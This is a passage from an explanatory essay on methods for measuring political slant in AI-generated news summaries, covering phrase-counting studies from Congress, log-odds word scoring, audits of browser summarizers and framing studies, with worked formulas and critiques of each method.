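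A summary can also hide where its words came from. Someone who reads a Russian state news site can take its owner into account, but the same phrase in an assistant's summary seems to come from a neutral source. Waight and colleagues compare this to laundering. Better fact-checking by models would not solve the problem, because a model can reject a government's false claims and still adopt its vocabulary. In a test described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than search engines on false claims from foreign propaganda, but the two cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates.

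Even clear evidence that an assistant's wording is slanted doesn't show whether anyone intended the slant, because ordinary training text can produce the same pattern. The Associated Press announced its decision to drop "illegal immigrant", so people who disagreed could object. An assistant's operator could make a similar change in a day without telling anyone.

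## Counting politically marked words

Outsiders could still detect such a change by collecting many of the assistant's answers and counting the words in them. Researchers have long measured slant in newspapers this way. They find phrases that one party uses much more than the other, then score each text by which party's usage it resembles. Nobody has to judge each text, and anyone can look at the list of phrases to see why a text got its score.

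### Learning the parties' phrases from Congress

*What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), by the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro, is the best-known study that counts politically marked words. It took its phrases from the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates in the American Congress. That year, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

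Gentzkow and Shapiro didn't pick such phrases by hand. Their software removed very common words such as "the", reduced the rest to stems so that "tax cut" and "tax cuts" counted as one phrase, and counted every two-word and three-word phrase by party. It then gave each phrase a chi-squared score, which is high if the parties use the phrase at different rates and use it often enough to make chance an unlikely explanation:

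> χ² = (R·D′ − D·R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

R and D are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase. R′ and D′ are the numbers of times they used all other phrases of the same length. If both parties use a phrase at the same rate, R·D′ equals D·R′ and the score is zero. The researchers dropped phrases that newspapers hardly ever use, such as "yield the remainder of my time", and phrases that newspapers use constantly. They kept the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length.

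The next step was to work out how strongly each phrase signals a speaker's politics. For a member of Congress c, let y_c be George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in that member's state or district. Let f_pc be the share of phrase p among all the times the member used any of the 1,000 phrases. For each phrase, Gentzkow and Shapiro fitted a straight line, f_pc = a_p + b_p·y_c. A positive slope b_p means that members from more Republican places use the phrase more. The slant of a newspaper n is then:

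> ŷ_n = Σ b_p(f_pn − a_p) / Σ b_p²

Here f_pn is the phrase's share in the newspaper, and Σ sums over all 1,000 phrases. A newspaper scores higher the more it uses phrases with positive slopes. The score estimates how Republican a district would be if its representative talked like the newspaper.

The score is noisy. Among members of Congress, it had a correlation of 0.61 with the actual vote share, so vote share explained about 37% of the variation in scores. If the score is equally noisy for newspapers, the other 63% of the variation among them is unrelated to their slant. Across newspapers that used the phrases at least 25,000 times in the year, the score had a correlation of 0.40 with readers' ratings of the newspapers' politics. The score also has no neutral point, so Gentzkow and Shapiro could compare newspapers with one another but not with unbiased reporting.

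### Very common and very rare words

The list depends heavily on how researchers rank the words. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared several ways of ranking words, using US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. The simplest method, subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's, made "to" a strongly Democratic word and "the" a strongly Republican one, because very common words produce large differences by chance. Dividing the rates instead favours rare words, and a word that only one party used gets an infinite ratio. The odds of a Republican using "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but for "April" they were 7.4 times.

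One of the solutions Monroe and colleagues recommend is a log-odds ratio with a prior:

> δ = ln[(y_R + α) / (n_R + α₀ − y_R − α)] − ln[(y_D + α) / (n_D + α₀ − y_D − α)]

In this formula, y_R and y_D are the numbers of times each party used the word, and n_R and n_D are the total numbers of words each party spoke. The prior is imaginary speech that the researchers add to each party's totals. It contains α₀ words, and α of them are the word in question. Monroe and colleagues set α in proportion to how common the word is in Senate speeches on all topics, so they start by assuming that the parties talk alike. They then divide δ by its standard error σ, where σ² ≈ 1/(y_R + α) + 1/(y_D + α), to get a score called z.

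Suppose each party speaks 100,000 words and α₀ is 10,000:

| | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Republican uses | 4 | 300 |
| Democratic uses | 0 | 100 |
| α | 0.2 | 20 |
| δ | 3.04 | 0.98 |
| σ | 2.29 | 0.11 |
| z | 1.3 | 9.2 |

A plain ratio would rank the rare word first. The rare word's z-score is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the common word's is far above it. In the abortion speeches, this method replaced "the", "of" and "not" on the Republican list with words such as "infant" and "brutal". Chi-squared gives nearly the same words as a z-score without the informative prior, so Gentzkow and Shapiro's list already avoided the worst of these problems.

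Chance also affects comparisons of whole vocabularies, because there are so many possible phrases that two groups who talk exactly alike will still seem to differ in a limited sample. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) showed in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* that this bias badly distorts standard measures. After correcting for it, they found that the difference between the two parties' speech in Congress stayed about the same for over a century, then grew sharply from the early 1990s. A comparison of two AI models based on a few dozen answers each will probably show some differences that are due to chance.

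### Applying the method to language models

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, counted Democratic and Republican phrases in text written by 28 language models. He used a chi-squared formula to choose 1,000 two-word phrases per party from the Congressional Record of 2010 to 2022, leaving out phrases that were rare in the *New York Times*. The Democratic phrases included "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and the Republican ones included "southern border" and "government spending". Each model wrote 5,160 texts, made up of 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures.

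To compare a model with a party, Rozado used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of shares differ. In bits, it runs from 0, if the shares are identical, to 1, if the two have no phrases in common. For two sets of shares P and Q, with M as their average:

> JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log₂(Q/M)

Imagine there are only two phrases. Party D uses them 80% and 20% of the time, party R uses them 20% and 80% of the time, and a model uses them 60% and 40% of the time. The average of the model and party D is 70% and 30%, so the calculation for D is:

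- Party D against the average: 0.8·log₂(0.8/0.7) + 0.2·log₂(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.037
- The model against the average: 0.6·log₂(0.6/0.7) + 0.4·log₂(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.033
- Half of each, added together: about 0.035 bits

The same steps give about 0.125 bits for party R, where the average is 40% and 60%, so the model's usage is closer to D's. Rozado subtracted the Republican divergence from the Democratic one, so a negative result, such as the −0.09 here, means that a model is closer to the Democrats.

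All 20 chat models Rozado tested were closer to the Democrats. The six base models, which have learned from web text but have had no further training as assistants, were also closer to the Democrats, but by much less. To check the method, he applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets and compared the results with ratings by AllSides, a company that places outlets on a scale from left to right. The correlation was 0.80, which is good evidence that the method works on large collections. But he scored each outlet's articles for a whole year together, roughly 3,000 at a time, so the correlation is only weak evidence that the method works on a single article.

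Rozado combined the word counts with three other measures and ranked Google's Gemini 1.5 models as the most biased of the chat models. That ranking is now out of date. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a *Washington Post* test of six newer models in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most balanced, presenting both sides in 93% of cases. The *Post* assessed arguments and didn't count words, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

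*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) is a more recent study that used party phrases. It compared biographies of American politicians on Wikipedia with those on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. The study mainly used a language model to estimate whether each sentence's author supported conservatives or liberals. By that measure, about nine in ten Republicans had a more conservative-sounding biography on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with about half of Democrats. As a check, the study used a list of party phrases. Typical Republican phrases were clearly more frequent in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but not in its biographies of Democrats. Comparing two articles about the same person is a better design than scoring each alone because it keeps the subject constant.

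### What a word list can mistake for slant

Some phrases on a party's list are everyday English. Rozado noticed this when he tested two models he had trained to be partisan. The left-wing one used far more Democratic phrases, but the right-wing one used only slightly more Republican ones. He suggested that "health insurance" and "domestic violence" may be more common in ordinary language than "balanced budget" or "marine corps", though he couldn't establish what ordinary language is. In the two-phrase example, if most English speakers also use the phrases 60% and 40% of the time, the model is writing normally but still scores as leaning towards D. This makes Rozado's comparisons between models more convincing than his finding that all of them lean left.

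Gentzkow and Shapiro left out one extreme case, the *Chicago Defender*, a newspaper with a mainly Black readership. It scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average, largely because it often used the phrase "African American", which Democrats in Congress say more often than Republicans do.

The *Defender* also shows how the choice of topic can look like slant. Parties differ in the subjects they discuss as well as the words they use for them, so many phrases on the lists simply name subjects. The 2005 Republican list includes "natural gas" and "Grand Ole Opry", a country music show. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) uses a list of right-leaning phrases that includes "border security" and "communist", so a fair summary of a border security bill would count as leaning right. Monroe and colleagues avoid much of this problem by sorting speeches by topic before they compare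 the parties. When they applied one of their methods to speeches congratulating sports teams, they found almost no partisan words.

Topic choice can also be a form of slant. If a model responds to a general request about crime by writing mostly about gun violence, that emphasis comes from the model. But the subject of a summary comes mostly from the article, and counting phrases can't separate the article's emphasis from the model's.

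Word counts also don't distinguish a newspaper's own words from those it quotes. Gentzkow and Shapiro checked seven phrases and found that 10% of their appearances in newspapers were in quotation marks. The figure was highest, at 36%, for "death tax", the phrase that best illustrates the method. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026), a study of French headlines, includes one from *Le Figaro* reporting that the politician François Bayrou had denounced the "deranged and murderous beast" of antisemitism. The loaded words are Bayrou's. Software can exclude text in quotation marks, but it would still count paraphrases such as "Republicans want to repeal the death tax". Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their main measure can't distinguish describing a position from supporting it, and a phrase list has the same limitation.

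Lists also go out of date, and Koch and Posztos's ends with the Congress that left office in January 2017. "Rosa Parks" is on the 2005 Democratic list, probably because the civil rights activist died that year. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) scores Reddit comments with a new list built from the 2021 Congressional Record, which includes "gas prices" for Republicans and "American rescue plan" for Democrats. Those phrases will date just as quickly. A word can even switch parties. Monroe and colleagues found that "vote" was a Democratic word in debates on judicial nominations when Bill Clinton was president and Republicans were blocking his judges. It became a Republican word under George W. Bush, when Democrats were blocking the nominees. An old list could therefore include words that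 are now only weakly partisan, or assign words to the wrong party.

### Too few phrases in one summary

A list that works for speeches in Congress may not work elsewhere. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the 1,000 most partisan phrases in congressional speech. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with the ideology of members of Congress who were not in its training data, but at only 0.23 with people's ratings of 250 segments of television news. The segments were about 800 words long, more than 25 times the length of the town's summaries.

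Their short length is only part of the explanation. Another method based on word choice, which compared cable news with broadcast news rather than relying on Congress, reached 0.82 on 224 of the same segments. That method may partly have recognized which channel a segment came from, but the gap still suggests that much of the problem was borrowing a vocabulary from a different kind of text. A list for AI summaries would probably work better if researchers built it from news articles or summaries whose slant people had already rated.

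A thirty-word summary is much harder to score because it may contain no listed phrase. Summaries A and B of the town's thefts probably contain none, although they differ in label, metaphor and cause. If a summary contains only one listed phrase, its score depends entirely on that phrase. In the two-phrase example, a summary that used one of the phrases once would score about −0.50 or +0.50, while the model's overall score is −0.09. Wang and colleagues scored comments that averaged only 34 words, but they used the scores to study trends across millions of comments. The scores agreed only modestly with those of seven language models, five of which had been trained on labelled political text.

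### Synonym pairs and repeated summaries

Some of these problems become smaller if researchers count only pairs of names for the same thing. Each time a text mentions the tax on the property of the dead, it has to call it something, so the share of mentions that use "death tax" doesn't depend on how often the text discusses taxes. These shares follow from the counts and ratios that Gentzkow and Shapiro give for 2005:

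| | "Death tax" as a share of both names |
|---|---|
| Republicans in Congress | 89% |
| *The Washington Times* | 43% |
| Democrats in Congress | 15% |
| *The Washington Post* | 7% |

The *Times* has a more conservative reputation than the *Post*, and the pair of terms ranks them in that order. But the *Post*'s use of "estate tax" doesn't show that it was to the left of the Democrats, because that is also the name in the statute. Comparing paired terms removes the effect of topic, but it doesn't show what share would be neutral.

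Good pairs are also scarce. Another in the 2005 list comes from a proposal to let people invest part of their Social Security contributions in what Republicans called "personal accounts" and Democrats called "private accounts". Frank Luntz, a Republican consultant, had advised candidates never to say "private accounts", because two-thirds of Americans wanted to "personalize" Social Security and only one-third wanted to "privatize" it. "War on terror" and "war in Iraq" also appear on opposite sides of the list, but they name different things. Many rival labels for immigrants and immigration policies differ in meaning too, so researchers should check that both labels in a pair mean the same thing. They should also record how often a model uses neither name, since a description such as "a tax on large inheritances" may be clearer than either.

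The remaining problem is that there may be too few mentions for a reliable count. This is easier to solve for AI models than for newspapers, because a researcher can request as many summaries as the budget allows. It takes about 100 mentions to distinguish a model that uses two names 60% and 40% of the time from one that uses them equally. If one summary in five mentions the subject, the researcher needs about 500 summaries. Pooling them reduces the noise, but it doesn't correct an outdated list or exclude phrases that are ordinary English.

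The 500 summaries should also come from many different articles. If the researcher summarizes one article 500 times and the article says "death tax", most of the summaries may do so too, and the count will mainly measure the article's wording. It would be better if half the articles used one name and half used the other. A model that only copies its sources would then use the two names about equally.

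## Comparing summaries with their sources

Counting phrases can show that a model prefers one name for a tax, but not how it changed a particular article. To measure that change, researchers rate the article and its summary on the same scale and subtract the article's rating from the summary's. The result is called the source-relative shift. Suppose a judge rates the local article on the town's thefts at +1 on a scale from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right). A summary rated 0 has a shift of −1, while a summary rated +1 has a shift of zero and leans right only because the article did.

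Other studies compare a model's summary with one that a person wrote. This is useful to a publisher who wants to know whether replacing human summarizers would add slant. But the person's summary may also be slanted differently from the article, so the comparison doesn't show how either summary differs from its source.

### Frames in one-sentence summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) made the second kind of comparison in *Frame In, Frame Out*. They collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 AI systems wrote of BBC articles, along with summaries written by people. In one case, a person wrote that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in burgers and sausages in South Africa, while an AI system wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both summaries could fit the article, but "scandal" adds a judgement.

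The researchers counted a summary as framed if it presented the article through an identifiable interpretive lens, for instance by using evaluative words, stressing some facts over others or assigning responsibility. This label doesn't record which side a frame favours, so a model could frame every summary and still be even-handed overall.

Three OpenAI models labelled the summaries by majority vote. To check this jury, an expert in framing labelled 320 of the summaries and consulted a second expert about uncertain cases. Raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is, because two raters who guess will often agree by chance. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa:

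> κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In this study, kappa was 0.616. The published error rates imply that the jury and the expert agreed on about 81% of the summaries, which is respectable given that chance would have produced about 50%.

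Pastorino and Moosavi used the expert's labels to correct the jury's. The expert considered 77.8% of the summaries that the jury had flagged to be framed, and 16.3% of those it had not flagged. Each flagged summary therefore counts as 0.778 of a framed summary, and each of the others as 0.163. If the jury flags 60 of 100 summaries, the corrected rate is:

> 0.6 × 0.778 + 0.4 × 0.163 ≈ 0.53, or 53%

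This correction works well for an average over all the systems, but less well for comparing them. The corrected rate can only fall between 16.3%, if the jury flags nothing, and 77.8%, if it flags everything. If the jury makes the same kinds of mistakes with every system, it wrongly flags almost one unframed summary in five, so even a system that never framed anything would score about 28%. The correction keeps the systems in the same order but shrinks the differences between them, so a gap of 10 points in the jury's labels becomes about 6.

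By this measure, people framed about 53% of their summaries of political news and 31% of those on health and science. The second figure is close to the 28% that a system with no framing would get. Larger models such as GPT-4 often exceeded the human rates, and nearly all of them did on political news. Smaller models often scored lower, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey a frame. Models with further training on the human-written BBC summaries had rates an estimated 8 to 19 points lower than the same models without it, and may have learned a plainer style from those summaries.

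The systems are old, however. They include GPT-2, and the newest are from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, so their ranking is weak evidence about current assistants. The study also didn't rate the BBC articles themselves. If the article on meat used the word "scandal", the AI summary was only repeating it.

### What web browsers do to the news

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (July 2026) compared summaries directly with their sources in the audit *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They used 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning. The assistants built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet each summarized every article, producing 41,331 summaries. The researchers used each browser's standard summary function, so the results reflect what ordinary users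 would have got in February and March 2026.

GPT-5.2 rated the ideological slant of each article and each summary from −2 to +2. Its instructions were to ignore the views of people whom the author merely quotes or describes, which word counts can't do. It also rated anger and fear, while a smaller classifier detected negative language. The table gives averages for the three browsers:

| | Articles with the feature whose summary was milder | Articles without it whose summary added it |
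|---|---|---|
| Ideological slant | 30.8% | 5.3% |
| Negative language | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The browsers reduced slant far more often than they introduced it. However, the first row compares shares of two groups of different sizes, because there were more neutral articles than slanted ones. Counting summaries instead, there were a little under four reductions for every addition.

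The browsers also differed more than these averages suggest. GPT-5.2 rated 61% of the articles neutral, compared with 63% of Comet's summaries, 68% of Chrome's and 75% of Edge's. Many of Comet's summaries were milder than the original articles, but enough others were more slanted that the share rated neutral hardly changed.

Some of the apparent shifts may come from the judge, GPT-5.2. Xia and colleagues checked it against a human annotator on 25 articles and their 75 summaries. The two gave the same ideological rating 80% of the time, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other (79%). But GPT-5.2 rated two-thirds of all the texts in the audit neutral, so a rater who always answered "neutral" would have matched it about 67% of the time. Most of its disagreements with the annotator were between neighbouring ratings, such as 0 and +1. These matter here, though researchers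 often treat them as minor, because a change from +1 to 0 counts as a reduction in bias. A summary also gives the judge much less text in which to find slant than the full article does.

The audit also checked the summaries' facts against the source articles. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%, while the remaining 14.7% could not be verified from it. The researchers examined 880 sentences by hand and found that wrong attribution was the most common error. For example, a summary might turn "A said X" and "B said Y" into "A and B said X and Y", which in a political dispute could credit people with claims they never made. Other errors were close to slant. One article reported that officials had apparently used keywords to choose which books to remove from a library. The summary specified keywords about gender and diversity and added "rather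 than academic merit", which the article only implied.

### Edge and right-leaning articles

A browser that made left-leaning and right-leaning articles milder equally often would at least be even-handed. Chrome and Comet came close to this, but Edge did not:

| Articles whose summary was more neutral | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 34% | 30% | 21% |
| Right-leaning | 53% | 28% | 19% |
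| Favourable to Republicans | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Critical of Republicans | 24% | 24% | 20% |

All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. Xia and colleagues suggest that this could happen even if the models aren't partisan. Articles often praise a party through a positive tone or one-sided quotations, which are easily lost in a summary. Criticism is more often the substance of an article, so a summary that omitted it would contain little.

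Something similar may explain why criticism of Democrats faded more often than criticism of Republicans. Articles critical of Republicans tended to focus entirely on that criticism, while criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article praising Republicans. This explanation comes from reading only 20 articles and their summaries, but figures from the whole collection support part of it. Of the articles critical of Democrats, 27% were also favourable to Republicans, compared with 14% of those critical of Republicans that were also favourable to Democrats.

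All three browsers summarized the same articles, so the articles' content can't explain why Edge differs from the other two. Xia and colleagues looked at Edge's wording. Where Comet wrote that an article argues it is misleading to blame Donald Trump for something, Edge wrote that the article discusses whether Trump is responsible and argues that the criticism oversimplifies key facts. Edge reported the argument too, but in a more neutral tone. Edge usually introduces its text as a "clear, concise summary", but sometimes replaces "concise" with "neutral". It did this for 6.6% of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. The researchers conclude that Edge may be biased towards toning down pro-Republican content. They couldn't determine whether this comes from Microsoft's instructions, the underlying model or something else.

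The outlet may also affect a summary's slant. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received a right-leaning summary and 1% a left-leaning one. Among neutral articles from left-leaning outlets, 6% received a left-leaning summary and almost none a right-leaning one. The assistants may have added slant that they associate with those outlets, or the articles may have contained hints of slant that GPT-5.2 missed.

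Xia and colleagues considered including Breitbart and ZeroHedge in the audit but left them out because the browsers consistently declined to summarize them. The results therefore don't cover these refusals.

### Immigration, lost hedges and a fire

The direction of the shift also depended on the subject. Xia and colleagues measured it for each topic with this formula:

> shift = (L→N − R→N) + (N→R − N→L)

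L→N is the share of left-leaning articles whose summaries became neutral, N→R is the share of neutral articles whose summaries leaned right, and so on. A negative result means that summaries moved left overall. The published percentages give these results for three topics:

| | L→N | R→N | N→R | N→L | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 16% | 36% | 2% | 10% | −28 points |
| Gender and diversity | 19% | 25% | 3% | 14% | −17 points |
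| Abortion | 29% | 36% | 4% | 10% | −13 points |

On some other topics, including guns, religion and the war between Israel and Hamas, summaries moved to the right. Xia and colleagues noticed that the direction often matched the party voters associate with the issue. Immigration was an exception, since its summaries moved left even though Americans have traditionally considered it a Republican issue. The audit doesn't explain this shift. Labels are one possible cause, because a model trained on articles from news organizations that avoid "illegal immigrant" might replace the term when summarizing an outlet that uses it. Someone could test this by counting labels in the 528 immigration articles and their summaries.

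Summaries sometimes made the news more alarming, even though they contained less anger. Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries in all three browsers did. This usually happened because the summary kept a worrying claim but weakened or dropped the hedges and context around it. One article from the broadcaster MSNBC had 20 paragraphs on whether Americans would receive "DOGE dividend checks", with calculations and quotations from both sides. The summaries opened by stating bluntly that the payments were almost certainly not coming. Another article, on a contested Democratic primary, was summarized as a story of "conflict" and "tension".

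In one unusual case, the article began with the news that firefighters had a fire under control and then explained how it started, while the summaries told the events in chronological order, beginning with the outbreak. The summaries were accurate and their order was reasonable, but GPT-5.2 rated them as more fearful than the article. One case can't show how often this happens. Lost hedges are the more serious problem because they change how certain a claim sounds.

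### Sentiment that changes in both directions

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) appears at first to contradict the audit. The study, which also tested how summaries of product reviews affect shoppers, found that models changed the sentiment of the source text in 26.42% of cases. An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), tested fewer models and found such changes in 21.86% of cases. Both versions treat these changes as a source of bias in readers, while the audit mostly presents milder summaries as an improvement.

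The two results are almost the same when expressed in the same form. In the earlier version, Alessa and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label each source and summary positive, neutral or negative, and counted every change of label. The audit's figures on negative language can be converted to the same form. About 49% of its articles were negative, and 34.8% of those had a milder summary, which is 17.1% of all summaries. Of the other 51%, 8.8% had a negative summary, which adds 4.5%. The browsers therefore changed the sentiment of 21.6% of articles, compared with 21.86% in the earlier paper.

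The studies do differ in the direction of the changes. This table compares the browsers with GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries of interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN:

| Share of all summaries | GPT-3.5-turbo, interviews | Browsers, articles |
|---|---|---|
| Became less negative | 11.3% | 17.1% |
| Became more negative | 8.7% | 4.5% |

The older model's summaries were more negative than the interviews nearly as often as they were less negative. Newer models may be milder, but the two studies also used different kinds of text (interviews and articles) and different classifiers. Only a test of old and new models on the same texts could separate these explanations.

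A summary can differ in sentiment from its source without distorting it. In an example from Alessa and colleagues, a customer praised a tablet's apps and appearance, complained about its storage and battery, and decided to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. But the summary mentioned the good points as well as the return, and a customer who returns a product isn't neutral about it. Sentiment also differs from slant, since an accurate summary of a report on a massacre will be negative without favouring either party.

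### Too much centre or too little?

Two studies conflict more sharply. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that AI summaries collapse towards the political centre, while *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) found that the centre nearly disappears.

Kennedy and colleagues had nine models summarize 1,000 articles, which the media rating company AllSides had labelled left, centre or right. Each model wrote four summaries of every article, with instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the summaries. Of those meant to lean right, it labelled 83% of Grok 4's as right-leaning, but only 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 7% of those by the small open model Qwen 3. It labelled most of the rest centrist. The researchers call this a failure and suggest that safety training may cause it, though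 they didn't test that. Anyone who wants neutral summaries might consider it a success when a model instructed to slant a summary writes a centrist one.

The faithful summaries are more relevant to ordinary use. For the commercial models, 41 to 44% of these got the same label as the source article, compared with the third expected from guessing. Most of the apparent loss of slant could come from errors by the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, which was also inaccurate on full articles. On a separate set of 12,000 articles, it matched about 47% of the AllSides labels (kappa = 0.205) and labelled too many articles as centrist.

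Huang and colleagues studied a different task, in which a model combines several articles about the same event. They gave 13 open models equal numbers of articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, then used a classifier to measure the share of each leaning in the summaries. They expected a third of each, but the centrist share was between 4% and 22%, depending on the model. Summaries from the largest Llama 3 model were 38% left-leaning, 5% centrist and 56% right-leaning. Models also differed in which way they leaned, with summaries from the largest Gemma 3 model 66% right-leaning and those from the smallest Qwen 2.5 model 54% left-leaning.

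The expected third is the weak point because it is correct only if the classifier would also divide the source articles into equal thirds. A classifier that rarely assigns the label "centre" would produce the same result even from perfectly faithful summaries. All 13 models' summaries had too little centre text, although the models came from three different companies. Huang and colleagues think the cause may be something common to the models' training text, or the task of summarizing itself, but all 13 results also depend on the same classifier. The quickest way to investigate the conflict would be to swap the evaluation methods, using Gemini 3 Pro on the combined summaries and the classifier on the single-article ones.

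Some other disagreements between studies may be due to the age of the models tested. *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2025) used 20,344 articles on divisive American issues and found that summaries by several well-known models favoured the Democrats, most of all on gun control. In the browser audit, however, summaries of articles about guns moved to the right. Vijay and colleagues did their work before the 2024 election, with the models of that time, and a company can change how its model summarizes with every new version.

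The studies also measured different things:

| Study | Compared the AI summary with | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Pastorino and Moosavi | a summary written by a person | any interpretive frame, whichever side it favours |
| Xia and colleagues | the source article | slant, support for a party and emotion |
| Alessa and colleagues | the source text | any change in sentiment |
| Kennedy and colleagues | the article's AllSides label, or the instruction | left, centre or right |
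| Huang and colleagues | equal shares of left, centre and right | the share of each leaning |

The same summary could do well on some of these measures and badly on others. If a browser turned an angry right-leaning article into a calm report on a "growing scandal", Xia and colleagues might record less slant, Alessa and colleagues might record a change in sentiment, and Pastorino and Moosavi might record a frame. Headlines about whether AI summaries are biased usually leave out which comparison the researchers made.

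### Attempts to prevent shifts

Researchers have tried to make models stay closer to their sources, with modest results. Alessa and colleagues tested 18 methods, some meant to preserve sentiment and others to prevent problems such as invented facts or too much attention to the beginning of a text. The simplest was a prompt that told the model it was an unbiased summarizer and should not alter the sentiment. With an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, this prompt reduced sentiment changes in news interviews from 21.9% to 21.0%, but increased them in product reviews from 14.5% to 15.2%.

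The most effective method for reviews made negative words less likely as the model wrote. It reduced sentiment changes to 13.6%, an improvement in only 9 of 1,000 reviews, which could easily be chance. It also raised the share of summaries that relied too heavily on the beginning of the review from 7.0% to 18.4%. In political news, suppressing negative words would itself slant the summary in favor of whoever the bad news was about.

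Huang and colleagues tried four prompts for combining articles fairly. The most consistent one gave step-by-step instructions to identify each viewpoint, represent it in proportion and add no opinions. None of the four did much to preserve the articles' attitudes towards the people and organizations they mentioned. The prompts also made summaries leave out more of those people and organizations. Having the largest model in each family choose the fairest of several summaries worked no better. It improved one measure for Llama, changed little for Qwen and made most measures worse for Gemma.

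This is difficult partly because the goals conflict. If four of six articles lean left, a summary should be two-thirds left-leaning to represent its sources in proportion, but one-third left-leaning to give each of three sides equal space. No prompt can achieve both, so a developer has to choose one goal before measuring whether the prompt worked.

### Is a milder summary a neutral one?

Most of these studies treat a move towards the centre as an improvement, but *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) argues that it can be a loss. In its example, an article quotes campaign groups that strongly condemned an American climate plan. A summary that uses "criticized" instead is accurate, but it hides how strongly the groups felt, which the journalist chose to show.

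The researchers gave models a list of the morally loaded words in each article and asked them to preserve as many as possible. With the largest Llama 3 model and a list compiled by people, the average summary kept 10.0 of these words, compared with 5.9 for an ordinary prompt. Standard measures of summary quality hardly changed. Online raters also judged how well the summaries preserved the passages they considered morally framed, and the average rose only from 3.15 to 3.33 on a five-point scale. The researchers warn that the method can add moral language to passages that were neutral in the article.

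The method treats all loaded words alike, though it matters whose words they are. If campaign groups condemned a plan, that is a fact about the groups, and a summary should report it without softening or exaggerating it. If the journalist called the plan shameful, a summary that repeats "shameful" without attribution adopts the journalist's opinion. The summary can instead drop the word or attribute it to the journalist.

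Toning down language can favour one side. Suppose residents of the town are furious that the council closed the youth programme. A summary that says "Residents have expressed concern" understates their opposition, which favours the council, yet a judge looking for emotion would rate it as more neutral. Detached language can also make harm vaguer. In the AI retellings, a "neutral observer" reduced perpetrators' responsibility more often than any other narrator.

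If summaries tone down one side more than the other, they can be slanted overall even when every change is towards neutral. Suppose someone reads equal numbers of articles rated −1 (left-leaning) and +1 (right-leaning), which average 0. If Edge makes 34% of the left-leaning articles and 53% of the right-leaning ones neutral and leaves the rest unchanged, the summaries average −0.66 and +0.47 respectively, or about −0.1 overall. That shift is small on a scale from −2 to +2, but it would affect everyone who used Edge's summaries, and nobody could detect it from any one summary.

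Xia and colleagues also point out that strong language can reveal where a journalist stands. A calm summary of a partisan article may remove that clue while keeping the article's choice of facts.

Many readers want the facts without the anger, and a summary that left out a reporter's insults would serve them well. Leaving out the reporter's claims as well would be a problem. If a writer argues that it is misleading to blame Trump, a summary that mentioned only a discussion of his responsibility would be milder but would omit the writer's conclusion. "The writer argues that blaming Trump is misleading" includes the conclusion and attributes it to the writer without using loaded words.

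## What experiments on readers of AI summaries show

A rating can show that a summary is more slanted than its article, but only an experiment on readers can show whether the difference changes their minds. Several teams have run such experiments since 2025, nearly all on Americans. Most of the effects were small, and most of the experiments compared texts that differed in more than their wording.

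### Four accounts of two historical events

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the Yale experiment on latent and prompting bias. The researchers gave summaries of two events to a sample of 1,912 people that matched the American population on several characteristics. One event was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a series of student protests in 1968, led by the Third World Liberation Front, which demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

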